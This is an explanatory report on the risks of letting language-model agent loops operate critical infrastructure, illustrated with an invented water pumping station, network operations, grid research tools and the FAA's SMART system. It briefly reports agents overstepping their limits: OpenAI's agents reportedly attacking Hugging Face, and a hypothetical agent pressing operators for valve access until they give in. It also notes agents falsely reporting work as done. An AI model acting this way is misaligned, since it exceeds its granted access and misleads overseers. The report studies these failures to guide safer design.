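# Risks of running critical infrastructure with continuously prompted language models

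## What is an agent loop, and what changes when it is connected to physical systems?

A language model is a program trained to continue text. Its output has no further effect until a person or another program acts on it. In a chatbot, a person reads the answer. Ordinary software can also carry out the action the answer names (a database query, a message, a change to a machine's settings), add the outcome to the input and call the model again. Repeating these steps can allow the model to operate other machines.

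Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure endangers public safety or essential services, such as power, water, transport, health care, telecommunications and the computing they depend on. Conventional automation has run much of it for decades, following rules that engineers wrote and tested in advance. A language model instead generates each action anew from the text it has just received. If a water utility prompts a model once a minute, it gets 1,440 answers a day, far more than any employee will read.

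### From text to action

An agent is a language model plus a harness, or wrapper, that runs it in a loop. Willison's *Designing agentic loops* (2025) defines an agent more briefly as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models. The harness runs the tools. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes the harness as the ordinary code around a model that determines when the model is used and controls its access to tools.

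Suppose a developer offers the model an operation, `set_pump_flow`, that takes a number of litres per second. The model can then return a line such as `{"name": "set_pump_flow", "arguments": {"litres_per_second": 55}}`. This line, known as a tool call, is only text, but its format is strict enough for a program to parse. The harness extracts the number, sends it to the pump's controller and returns a result to the model. Anthropic explains that the model receives the tool's description and the result, but never the code that runs the tool. If that code returns "accepted" as soon as it sends the command, the model has no other information about whether the pump sped up.

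The model keeps nothing from one step to the next, so any continuity in the agent's behaviour comes from text that the harness sends again. Anthropic describes its programming interface as stateless, which means every call must include the whole conversation so far. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the same practice in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. Each new request repeats the previous one exactly and adds the latest tool call and its result at the end.

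In outline, the program looks like this:

```
history = [instructions, list of tools, task]
rounds = 0
repeat:
    prompt = join(history)
    reply = call_model(prompt)
    append reply to history
    if reply contains no tool call: stop
    action = parse(reply)
    result = execute(action)
    append result to history
    rounds = rounds + 1
    if rounds == limit: stop
```

The harness joins the instructions, the tool descriptions and the task into one prompt, calls the model and stores the reply. A reply without a tool call counts as the final message and ends the loop. Otherwise the harness parses the reply, executes the action, appends the result and repeats the loop. Only the `execute` line affects anything outside the program, so any check meant to block a bad action has to run before it.

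A model call can end before the task is finished because the reply hit a length limit or the model refused, and Anthropic leaves it to the developer's application to handle such cases. When tools run on Anthropic's own servers, the company caps the number of rounds and returns an unfinished task as paused. A person at a keyboard can notice a cut-off reply and ask again, but an unattended harness needs a rule for each case, written in advance.

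The prompt also grows with every round, but the model's context window limits how much text it can take into account at one step. Bolin points out that this limit covers input and output together, and that an agent might exhaust it by making hundreds of tool calls on a single request. When the history passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list that represents it, a process called compaction. An early version asked the model for a plain-text summary. The current version includes an encrypted item that the user can't read, which matters to anyone who later has to reconstruct why an agent acted as it did.

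### Loops around the loop

The program above handles one task and ends. To keep an agent running, developers put a second loop around it that restarts the first on a schedule, after an alarm, or when the work fails a test of completeness. The programmer Armin Ronacher describes this outer loop in *The Coming Loop* (2026). When the model returns its final message, the outer harness may continue the same session with another message, start a fresh session with an altered prompt, or send the task to a different machine. With only the inner loop, the model's final message ends the work and a person reviews it, but the outer harness treats that message as another input and determines whether the task is over.

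A sub-agent is an agent loop that another loop starts by calling a tool. It has its own instructions and history, and it returns its result to the loop that started it. In an article that O'Reilly republished in 2026, Addy Osmani describes how Codex runs several sub-agents at once and merges their results. Commonly, one sub-agent explores, one writes and one checks. Osmani considers the separate checker the most useful part, because a model judges its own code too leniently. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, similarly has a mode in which a separate small model checks after every turn whether the user's stopping condition is met. Even with such checks, Osmani says, an agent's report that the work is done doesn't prove that it is.

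This way of working became popular among software developers in 2026. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, said he no longer prompts the model himself: "My job is to write loops." The developer Peter Steinberger gave similar advice, and Osmani uses the term "loop engineering" for designing a system that prompts the agent in one's place. Goldman (2026) reports in the *Fortune* article *Anthropic’s Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code, says...* that Cherny says he sometimes oversees tens of thousands of agents at once. This is a vendor's claim about his own product, and it doesn't measure the quality of the agents' work.

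Ronacher is more useful on that point because he expects loops to spread but dislikes much of what they produce. He has seen them do well at translating programs between languages, running performance experiments and scanning for security problems, where either a test can check the result or nobody needs to keep it. On code meant to last, he finds that each round tends to add another small defence against a local failure, so the program looks sturdier but becomes harder to understand. His evidence is his own experience, but the condition he identifies also applies in other fields. Unlike a developer who can throw away a bad draft, a utility can't take back water that has already flowed.

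### The equipment at a pumping station

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes. In an invented example, a small utility pumps treated water up to a tank on a hill, and the water then flows down by gravity to a town of 15,000 people. The tank has a floor area of 100 square metres and is 5 metres deep, so it holds 500 cubic metres. The pump can deliver up to 110 litres per second.

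The basic unit of OT is the control loop. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes a loop in which a sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the set-point, and an actuator such as a valve or motor carries out the controller's command. At the station, the sensor is a flow meter, the actuator is the pump motor, and the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer with a fixed program. Once an operator enters a set-point of 55 litres per second, the PLC adjusts the motor until the meter shows 55 and then keeps the flow at that rate.

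One control loop can supply the set-point for another, and NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. At the station, a slow loop could monitor the tank level and choose the flow set-point for the fast loop. Utilities normally leave this to an operator or a simple rule, with the help of a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which polls remote sites at intervals (NIST's examples are 5 and 60 seconds), displays the readings in a control centre, sends out new set-points and monitors for alarms. A SCADA server thus already collects data and issues commands on a timer, much as a harness does. An agent changes how the readings are turned into commands.

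Hazardous plants add a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Engineers often keep it independent of the main controls so that it still works if they fail. According to NIST, these systems are typically used in chemical, refinery and nuclear processes, and a town's pumping station may well have something simpler. The invented station has a float switch, on its own wire, that cuts power to the pump when the water reaches 4.8 metres. For low water it has only an alarm, at 1.5 metres, because a switch can't refill the tank.

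Engineers use the Purdue model to describe where equipment or software sits, ordering devices and networks by their distance from the physical process. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies use this model in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

| Purdue level | Contents | At the pumping station |
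|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators | Level sensor, flow meter, pump motor |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as PLCs | The PLC that holds the pump at its set-point |
| 2 | Local supervision: SCADA systems and operator screens | The server and screen for changing set-points |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, including databases of past readings | The record of levels and flows |
| 4 and 5 | Enterprise and business networks | Maintenance planning, billing, e-mail |

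According to CISA, predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3, for instance to spot a failing machine early, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant. The agent in the example, however, writes set-points at level 2.

### Three minutes of the loop

The outer loop starts the agent once a minute. The harness assembles a prompt from the standing instructions (keep the tank between 2.5 and 4.5 metres), the description of `set_pump_flow`, a record of the past hour and the latest readings. The model may change the flow once per run or leave it alone. The following example shows the start of a morning, when demand rises as people get up.

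| Time | New readings in the prompt | Model's output | Harness's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Level 3.00 m; town draws 50 l/s; pump delivers 30 l/s | Tool call: set flow to 55 l/s | Sends 55 to the PLC and records "accepted" |
| 06:01 | Level 2.99 m; town draws 52 l/s; pump delivers 55 l/s | Text only: level steady, no change needed | Records the text and ends the run |
| 06:02 | Level 2.99 m; town draws 60 l/s; pump delivers 55 l/s | Tool call: set flow to 65 l/s | Sends 65 to the PLC and records "accepted" |

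The table omits the second call that the harness makes to the model after each accepted command. In that call, the model ends the run with a short note, which also goes into the record. By 06:02, the prompt therefore contains both recent measurements from the plant and the model's own earlier comments on them.

A few lines of conventional code could do everything in the table, probably better. A utility would want a language model for the less regular parts of the job, such as responding to a notice that a main will be closed for maintenance at noon, or to a phone message in which the fire brigade asks for more pressure. CISA wants operators to decide first whether an established method would be enough.

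### A wrong answer and a wrong set-point

When a chatbot gives the wrong capacity for a tank, the reader can doubt the figure, look it up or ignore it. If the model returns 5 instead of 55 at 06:00, the PLC cannot detect the error and throttles the pump to 5 litres per second. If the town is drawing, say, 60, the tank loses 3.3 centimetres a minute. The low-level alarm sounds after about 45 minutes, and the tank is empty after an hour and a half.

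That leaves time to correct the mistake, and the loop may well do so. The prompt at 06:01 will show a pump flow far below demand, and the model can try again every minute. This is an advantage of running in a loop, as long as the readings are accurate and the model responds to them. But a later set-point can't undo every mistake. Stopping a pump abruptly can send a pressure wave through the main and burst a pipe within seconds.

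When an agent connected to physical equipment stops, its last command stays in force, whereas closing a chat window has no further effect. If the connection to the model fails at 06:03, the PLC keeps delivering 65 litres per second because that was the last command. If nobody notices until night, when the town draws only 10 litres per second, the level will rise from 3 metres to the float switch in just under an hour.

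Physical systems also have stricter timing requirements. NIST notes that office computing can tolerate some delay, whereas OT responses are time-critical and some systems need them to be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Language models fit that requirement poorly because, as CISA notes, their engineers usually build in some randomness, so identical inputs can produce different outputs. The agencies also warn that AI systems may miss a plant's strict deadlines. An agent could hardly take over the PLC's fast loop. A one-minute cycle is more plausible, though the minute has to cover every call to the model and any wait for a person.

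Operators also often cannot fix misbehaving software by restarting it. NIST notes that they must often plan OT outages days or weeks ahead, and that even momentary downtime may be unacceptable. Other services depend on the plant, too. NIST's guide gives a hypothetical example in which a power grid's control system loses its microwave link, a large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance leads to a blackout that affects water treatment and sewage. In the town below the tank, people on dialysis and a fire station depend on the water. Unlike a chatbot's users, the town's residents did not choose to consult a model.

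### Four levels of authority

How much of this risk a utility takes on depends largely on how much authority it gives the agent. There are four levels of authority, and CISA describes arrangements that correspond to each but does not rank them this way.

- Read only: the agent can query levels and flows and explain last night's dip, but it has no route to the pump.
- Recommend: the agent proposes 55 litres per second, and an operator who agrees enters the number through the utility's usual procedure for changes.
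- Act after approval: the agent issues the tool call, and the harness holds it until a named person accepts it. This is an approval step.
- Act alone: the harness executes the call at once. CISA urges caution here, because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

Experience with programming agents shows how tempting the last level can be. Willison reports that Claude Code asks for approval of almost every command by default, which he finds tedious and a serious limit on what the agent can achieve. Comparable products all have a mode that approves everything. He calls that mode very dangerous but key to the most productive results, and he believes that most people who use it accept the risk instead of isolating the agent first. A utility with a one-minute cycle would be similarly tempted, since approval at the third level could mean 1,440 interruptions a day.

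Technical restrictions set the agent's authority level, not a sentence in the prompt. Bolin describes two separate mechanisms in Codex, a text that tells the model what its permissions are and when to ask the user, and a sandbox that restricts which files and networks the agent's commands can reach. The sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies, so tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits. Likewise, for the agent at the pumping station to be "read only", the harness must hold no credentials for writing to the PLC. The utility can also set the level separately for each tool. In the example, the agent acts alone on pump flow, needs an operator's approval to open the valve to the neighbouring town's network, and has no tool for the float switch.

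## Where are language models already connected to essential services, and what may they do there?

According to public evidence, essential services use language models mostly in their offices, to work on documents and exported data, and much less in the systems that move water or switch power. The joint guidance from CISA and eight other agencies in seven countries, dated 3 December 2025, gives the broadest account. It describes older predictive models near the equipment and language models in the business networks.

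### What runs at each level of a plant

A predictive model is trained on past measurements to return one kind of answer, such as the chance that a bearing will fail. According to CISA, some modern PLCs already run small models of this kind to spot anomalies or balance loads. One level up, predictive models search SCADA data for early signs of a fault and alert the operator. At level 3, they use stored readings to forecast when a machine will need maintenance. CISA's example of a use for language models and agents is improving the workflow between a company's business staff and its engineers.

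The division is practical because an engineer can check a failure forecast against years of recorded failures before anyone relies on it, and a bad forecast often does little harm. In CISA's fictional example, a company wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the listed risk is that somebody replaces equipment too early. At the pumping station, a predictive model could forecast the morning's demand from past mornings, while a language model could handle the notice about the closed main.

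CISA and the other agencies also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can produce plausible but false information. That would keep an agent away from the float switch at the pumping station. The agent could still advise a person who makes the final decision, but the agencies warn that false information given to operators can also lead to unsafe conditions and damaged equipment.

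CISA's overview by level lists established and potential uses but no operators, dates or numbers of installations, so it doesn't show what a particular power company, waterworks, nuclear plant or hospital runs. Because it is a year old, it also doesn't show whether any of them moved a language model to level 3 or below during 2026. An agent like the pumping station's would have been unusual when the guidance came out.

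### Telecommunications and cloud operations

Language models are better suited to networks and cloud services than to pumps, because staff already run networks and cloud services largely through text. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews how models are used to operate networks and computing services. Much of the information an engineer needs during a fault is in work orders, manuals and handover notes, scattered across many tools. Early deployments used models to group events, analyse incidents afterwards or help write database queries. Newer agents plan several steps, call command-line tools and sometimes change configurations directly.

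Bilal and colleagues give the example of a service that slows down after a routine software update. The agent looks up recent changes and who owns the service. It then runs a few queries on logs and measurements to distinguish the likely causes, and proposes a remedy such as switching off the new feature or moving traffic elsewhere. Up to this point it has only read data and recommended an action. If the agent will also apply the remedy, the proposal should first pass automatic checks. The remedy should then be applied to a small part of the system, with a rule for undoing it if things get worse.

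They describe an agent's authority as a ladder and define each rung $k$ by three sets:

$$A_k = (R_k, W_k, G_k)$$

Here $R_k$ contains the tools that only fetch information, $W_k$ the tools that can change something, and $G_k$ the checks that the agent can't bypass. For the pumping station, $R_k$ would contain the queries for level and flow, and $W_k$ would contain `set_pump_flow`. $G_k$ might contain a rule that rejects any set-point above 110 litres per second. Bilal and colleagues also separate proposing a change from executing it, so an agent can draft a new router configuration but not install it. This matches the difference between the second authority level and the two above it.

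The definition is useful for spotting vague claims. For example, a supplier who says that an agent "manages the network" hasn't said which tools are in the second set or whether the third set is empty.

Bilal and colleagues drew on 185 records, with a search that ran to 28 August 2026, and concluded that the evidence for safe operation doesn't keep pace with the authority given to agents. The evidence is comparatively strong for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete for agents that change configurations and for closed loops in which an agent keeps making changes and checking the results itself.

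Their method separates direct tests of language models on operational tasks from evidence about older network tools, ideas borrowed from other fields, and official standards. Without this separation, a long list of publications can give a misleading impression. A program that verifies router configurations may be excellent, but this doesn't show that a language model has ever worked safely with that program checking its output. Likewise, a good benchmark score shows that an agent can perform a task, but not that a company can safely deploy it. Bilal and colleagues add that methods based on causal reasoning and maps of dependencies can often locate faults with less computing and in a way that people can follow.

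The review is a synthesis of research and was not meant to count every relevant paper, let alone every deployment. It supports a claim about how good the evidence is, but not an estimate of how many telephone companies or cloud providers let an agent write to live equipment.

### Power grids and the design of controllers

In electricity, GridMind, Grid-Agent and PowerAgent are research systems that let a language model run power-flow tools. A power-flow program calculates the voltages and line loads across a grid for a given pattern of generation and demand. An engineer can use it to check whether taking one line out of service would overload another. In all three systems, the language model turns a request into a calculation, a conventional program does the arithmetic, and the model explains the answer.

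Running such a calculation doesn't require a connection to a live grid. These systems are therefore evidence that models can operate engineering software, but not that control rooms let them open breakers. However, a model can move quickly from analysis to control, without any change to the model itself, if a harness that calls a power-flow program also receives a tool for sending switching commands.

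Engineers can also use language models before a control system goes into service. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) reviews their use in designing controllers and in related research, such as writing simulation code, cleaning data and turning experimental logs into reports. It presents the models as extending engineers' abilities, not replacing them. It also mentions traffic management and transport as growing applications, but this mention doesn't establish who operates a system or how much authority it has.

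Using a model to help design a control system carries a different kind of risk from running the system with an agent loop. Suppose an engineer at the water utility asks a model to draft the PLC's program. She can test the draft on a simulated tank for a week before installing it, and the PLC will then run the same program every day. A mistake may survive the tests, but it stays in the program, where somebody can find it, whereas an agent that chooses a set-point every minute can make a new mistake each time.

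### Air traffic planning

In 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), an AI tool for planning air traffic. It combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to forecast where traffic will exceed capacity so that specialists can plan around the problem. The start-up Air Space Intelligence is building it under a 12-year, $875 million contract, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*.

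The FAA started using SMART around Washington on 21 September and extended it on 10 November to all 22 en route centres, the regional facilities that direct high-altitude traffic. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, specialists in Washington analyse the output and send scheduling recommendations to a national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to individual facilities, where local managers accept or reject them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. SMART therefore has the second authority level, "recommend".

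The FAA's SMART system is probably not a language model. Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, reports that it uses predictive machine learning and no generative AI. This fits ExecutiveGov's description of the technology as predictive modelling, though a news report is weak evidence of how a system works internally. WTVF's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* quotes a letter of 13 October in which House Democrats requested an audit, partly because SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". That worry applies mainly to generative models. Their complaint that controllers had little say in the development and received limited training would apply to any new tool.

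According to the FAA's own figures, SMART rerouted 180 flights before its national expansion, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day over the 50 days since its launch. AVweb reports no comparison with what specialists achieved using their older tools. On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers had asked for details of a planned 90-day evaluation and for a suspension until the FAA answered their questions. The agency expanded SMART nationwide well before 90 days had passed. Davis notes that officials told reporters testing, training and assessments had come first, but AVweb says the 10 November announcement didn't address the lawmakers' questions about them.

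The table brings these uses together. Where a source describes a type of use without a named operator, the table gives none.

| Use | Operator and date | Stage | Language model? | Authority | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detection and maintenance forecasts in plants | None named; December 2025 | In use or possible | Mostly no | Usually alerts or recommends | CISA |
| Business workflows and exported plant data | None named; December 2025 | Typical use | Often | Not specified | CISA |
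| Diagnosis of network and cloud faults | None named; review to August 2026 | Research and early deployments | Yes | Read only or recommend | Bilal and colleagues |
| Changes to network configurations | None named; review to August 2026 | Thinner evidence | Yes | After approval or alone | Bilal and colleagues |
| GridMind, Grid-Agent, PowerAgent | No grid operator | Research | Yes | Runs calculations | Their developers |
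| SMART | FAA; September and November 2026 | Deployed nationwide | Reportedly no | Recommend | FAA officials; Davis on the type of AI |

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

On a Friday afternoon, three days after SMART's national launch, radar and radio communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 en route centres. The FAA stopped departures across the country, which its question-and-answer page, *Nationwide Ground Stop*, describes as a precaution. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* relays the agency's account that the trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, that some radio frequencies and radar feeds remained available, and that traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop.

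The new tool, SMART, came under suspicion within hours. Carr's *Could the FAA's AI Rollout be Connected to the National Ground Stop?* reports that when a reporter asked about AI, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin answered that "you just can't rule out anything at this point". Mullin said officials were looking into a possible link to SMART but had no initial indication of one. Air Space Intelligence denied any involvement, and the heads of the Transportation Department and the FAA joined in the denial on Saturday. The company had an obvious interest in denying it, and officials had not yet identified the underlying fault.

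On the first evening, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed old switches, routers and copper lines. "It got overloaded," he said. Rose, Kim and Chappell (2026), in *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos*, note that he couldn't explain why the network would overload on an otherwise normal day.

Over the next days the FAA traced the load to newly installed equipment. The network had been receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and its older parts became unstable. Work at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, appeared to have triggered problems at another site in Amarillo, Texas, where technicians had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. The network stabilised after L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, blocked both sites. That recovery is better evidence than any of the denials, and there is no obvious way for a scheduling recommendation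 to make a router in Arkansas flood a network.

The latest official account came on 1 December, when FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave a House subcommittee the findings of a preliminary analysis. According to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install the El Dorado router on 21 October. He returned on 13 November, unaware of a fault in the fibre-optic line that kept the router from configuring itself properly. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through". The installation then set off a cascade on a backup copper line, sending a large number of signals to the en route centres.

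L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre, according to a company statement described in Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). The company also says it has completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic, as the Associated Press reports in *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Duffy and the router maker Cisco reply that the two types can work together if they are integrated properly, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. The maker of the other router says its product performed as L3Harris had configured it. Cisco adds, based on its own analysis, that L3Harris was slow to detect the instability, which prolonged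 the disruption. An inspector general is investigating.

These accounts all describe a flood of messages from new routers, but they differ over who should have prevented it. Duffy wants $50 billion for modernisation, which gives him a reason to stress the age of the equipment, while the contractor and the router makers each have a reason to blame a product or decision that wasn't theirs. None of the accounts involves SMART.

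An outage soon after a software launch is weak evidence that the software caused it, because large networks change all the time. SMART went national three days before the ground stop, the Amarillo equipment was about three weeks old, and the El Dorado router was installed the day of the ground stop, so timing alone could point to any of the three. The nationwide ground stop of 2023 also prompted fears of a cyberattack but had an ordinary cause. The FAA found that contract workers had accidentally deleted critical files.

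The same problem would arise at the pumping station if the tank ran low three days after the utility installed its agent, on the same day a contractor replaced the flow meter. The agent's own explanation wouldn't be enough to establish the cause. The engineer would need the harness's record of each tool call, the PLC's separate record of the set-points it received, and a tank reading that doesn't depend on the new meter. If the harness sent 55 and the PLC received 55, she should check the meter or the pump. If the harness sent 5, she should check the model's prompt. Without separate records, people will tend to blame the agent because it is new and unfamiliar, or its supplier will persuade them that it wasn't at fault, and either way the utility won't know what to repair.

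## How does repeated prompting turn small errors into operational failures?

Every turn of an agent loop is another chance to make a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, and no step affects another, the probability that $n$ steps all succeed is

$$P = p^n$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $n = 100$, the chance of an error-free run is about 0.37, so nearly two runs in three contain at least one error. To have a 99% chance of completing the pumping station's 1,440 daily steps without an error, the agent could average only about seven errors per million steps.

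If, for illustration, one in 10,000 of the agent's actions is unsafe, an agent that acts once a minute would take an average of 1,440 × 0.0001 = 0.144 unsafe actions a day, or about 53 a year. Leaving the pump alone counts as an action, because it can also be the wrong choice. The agent would take 10,080 actions in a week, and the chance that none of them is unsafe is about 0.37.

The formula can overestimate the risk because agents can notice and repair errors, such as a set-point of 5 litres per second instead of 55. If the agent corrects nine in ten of its unsafe actions before they do harm, about five a year remain.

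It can also be too optimistic about the damage, because errors can share a cause. Suppose that all 53 errors in a year are set-points of 5 litres per second at times when the town draws 60. If they fall on 53 different days, each lowers the tank by about 3 centimetres, which the next run can restore. If a confusing maintenance notice in the prompt causes all 53 in a row, the level drops from 3 metres to 1.25, well below the low-level alarm. The yearly average is the same in both cases. In the second case, the utility also sees 364 faultless days, which could easily persuade it that the agent is safe.

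### Errors that stay in the prompt

An invented explanation can be harder to correct than a wrong set-point, because the next readings contradict the set-point but can agree with the explanation. Suppose that at 06:30 the pump delivers 65 litres per second, the town draws 80, and the level is falling by 0.9 centimetres a minute. Although nobody has told it so, the model writes in its closing note that the neighbouring town is borrowing water for a short test and that demand will soon drop.

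At 06:31 the harness puts this note into the prompt, next to the real readings. The model now has an explanation for the falling level, so it leaves the pump alone and repeats the explanation. By 07:20 the level has fallen 45 centimetres, and the record holds about fifty notes that agree with one another, all based on a single guess.

*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists among the risks of agents that keep a memory that invented facts can influence later reasoning and that errors in memory can reinforce themselves. Researchers therefore recognise the problem, but the survey's classification does not show how often it would occur in a plant.

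Text that the agent needs can also drop out of the prompt. The harness at the station always sends the standing instructions, which include the limits on the tank level, but it sends only the past hour of the record. At 09:00 an operator types that the pump must not exceed 70 litres per second until the next evening, because a crew has put a temporary clamp on the main. At 10:01 the message is more than an hour old, so the harness no longer sends it.

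The utility could lengthen the agent's memory by having the model summarise older history, much as Codex does when a session grows too long. But a summary keeps only what the model judged important at the time. On a quiet afternoon, with the pump at 40 litres per second, a limit of 70 has no visible effect, and the model may reduce the whole morning to "level normal, maintenance crew on site". At 18:00 demand rises to 90 and the model sets the pump to 95. This is reasonable given its prompt, but it exceeds the limit, which no later call can recover from the summary. If the harness encrypts the summary, the operator can't check whether her instruction is still there.

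### Old readings and late answers

Bilal and colleagues list outdated evidence as one of the new kinds of failure that agents introduce into network and cloud operations. Suppose the station loses its radio link to the tank at 10:00, when the level is 3.20 metres. The SCADA server keeps showing the last value it received, and the harness copies that value into every new prompt. The pump delivers 90 litres per second and the town draws 60, so the actual level is rising by 1.8 centimetres a minute.

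A careful model might detect that the two flows don't fit a steady level. A model that relies on the level alone will conclude every minute that no change is needed. After about an hour and a half, the water reaches the float switch, which stops the pump at high flow. Such an abrupt stop can burst a main. The model needs the time of each measurement, so printing the current time at the top of the prompt wouldn't help.

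Correct readings also age while the model works. Suppose firefighters open hydrants at 06:20:05, just after the harness has collected its readings, and draw an extra 40 litres per second. The next readings go out at 06:21:00, the model takes 25 seconds to answer, and the pump speeds up at 06:21:30. In those 85 seconds the hydrants lower the tank by 3.4 centimetres, which hardly matters. The time left before the water reaches a lower limit is

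$$t = \frac{A\,(h - h_{\min})}{q_{\text{out}} - q_{\text{in}}}$$

where $A$ is the tank's floor area, $h$ the level, $h_{\min}$ the limit, and $q_{\text{out}}$ and $q_{\text{in}}$ the flows out and in. With the tank at 3 metres, a limit of 2.5 metres and a shortfall of 40 litres per second, the agent has about 21 minutes.

In a town without a tank, where the pump feeds the pipes directly, pressure would drop within seconds and the same answer would come too late. An engineer can therefore judge a supplier's figure for the model's response time only by comparing it with how long the process takes to reach a limit.

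### Retries and impossible tasks

When a harness gets no reply from the PLC, either the command or only the reply may have been lost. Programmers usually make the harness send the command again. This is harmless for "set the flow to 65", because the second command changes nothing, but three copies of "raise the flow by 10" raise it by 30.

Repeating a "start the pump" command can damage the motor, because each start draws a heavy current and heats the windings. Suppose the utility gives the agent a `start_pump` tool, the pump's maker allows six starts an hour, and a fault trips the pump shortly after each start. The harness tries each command up to three times before reporting a failure to the model. The model then calls the tool again, for three calls in all. The motor therefore starts nine times in a single run, exceeding its hourly limit, and a minute later the outer loop runs the agent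 again. The programmer who set the harness to three attempts may not have considered that the model would also retry.

Conventional equipment can also cause harm by repetition, as the new routers on the FAA's network did in November 2026. A language model adds retries that no engineer specified, and it may switch to a different tool when the first one fails.

Some tasks can't succeed however often the agent tries. Suppose a main bursts and 140 litres per second leave the tank. The pump can deliver at most 110, so the level falls by 1.8 centimetres a minute even at full speed, and much of the extra water ends up in the street. An operator would look for the burst and isolate it. The agent is told to keep the level above 2.5 metres, and the outer loop restarts it every minute with that target still unmet. The limit on rounds in the agent's program doesn't help, because the count resets to zero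 with each new run.

Schneier and Raghavan compare this kind of behaviour to the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps filling a cistern until the house floods. They attribute it to the model and harness together. In one of their examples, Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar in a web application. The agent found the fault after opening browsers, writing its own screenshot tool, building a page to reproduce the fault and setting up a local web server to take measurements.

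Such resourcefulness is often useful in debugging, where the agent works on the developer's own machine, but it is riskier when the agent's tools reach other people's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for several days, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. At the station, an agent that can't restore the level with the pump might ask to use the neighbouring town's valve every minute until an operator approves the request just to stop the interruptions.

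### How reliable are agents on long tasks?

If the harness sent the 06:02 prompt three times, randomness in the model's answers might lead it to set the flow to 65 the first time, set it to 70 the second and leave it unchanged the third. All three answers could be acceptable, but one good answer in a replay is weak evidence that the next will be good. To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in 10,000 is unsafe, the utility would need about 30,000 independent trials with no unsafe actions, which would take about three weeks at one trial a minute.

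The best-known measurements of how reliability falls as tasks get longer come from METR, a US non-profit that tests advanced AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined in the same way.

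*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, gives METR figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025. The model had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. If the number of steps grows in proportion to human time and errors are independent, $p^n$ gives an 80% horizon about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes, which is much longer than the measured 25.

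One reason may be that the model fails some tasks every time. In METR's repeated runs of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were a coin toss, six successes in a row would occur on only one task in 64, so the failures are far from independent. If the model at the pumping station always failed on a certain kind of maintenance notice, trying again would not help.

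A utility would want much higher reliability than 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two horizons puts the 99% point at roughly half a minute, but the shape of the curve is uncertain at such lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. If so, splitting a half-hour job into two-minute pieces may do little to make each piece more reliable, and it gives the agent more pieces to get wrong.

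Measurements of the longest time horizons have become less certain as models improve. METR (2026) enlarged its test suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take a person eight hours or longer. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) gives the same model's 80% horizon as 4 hours.

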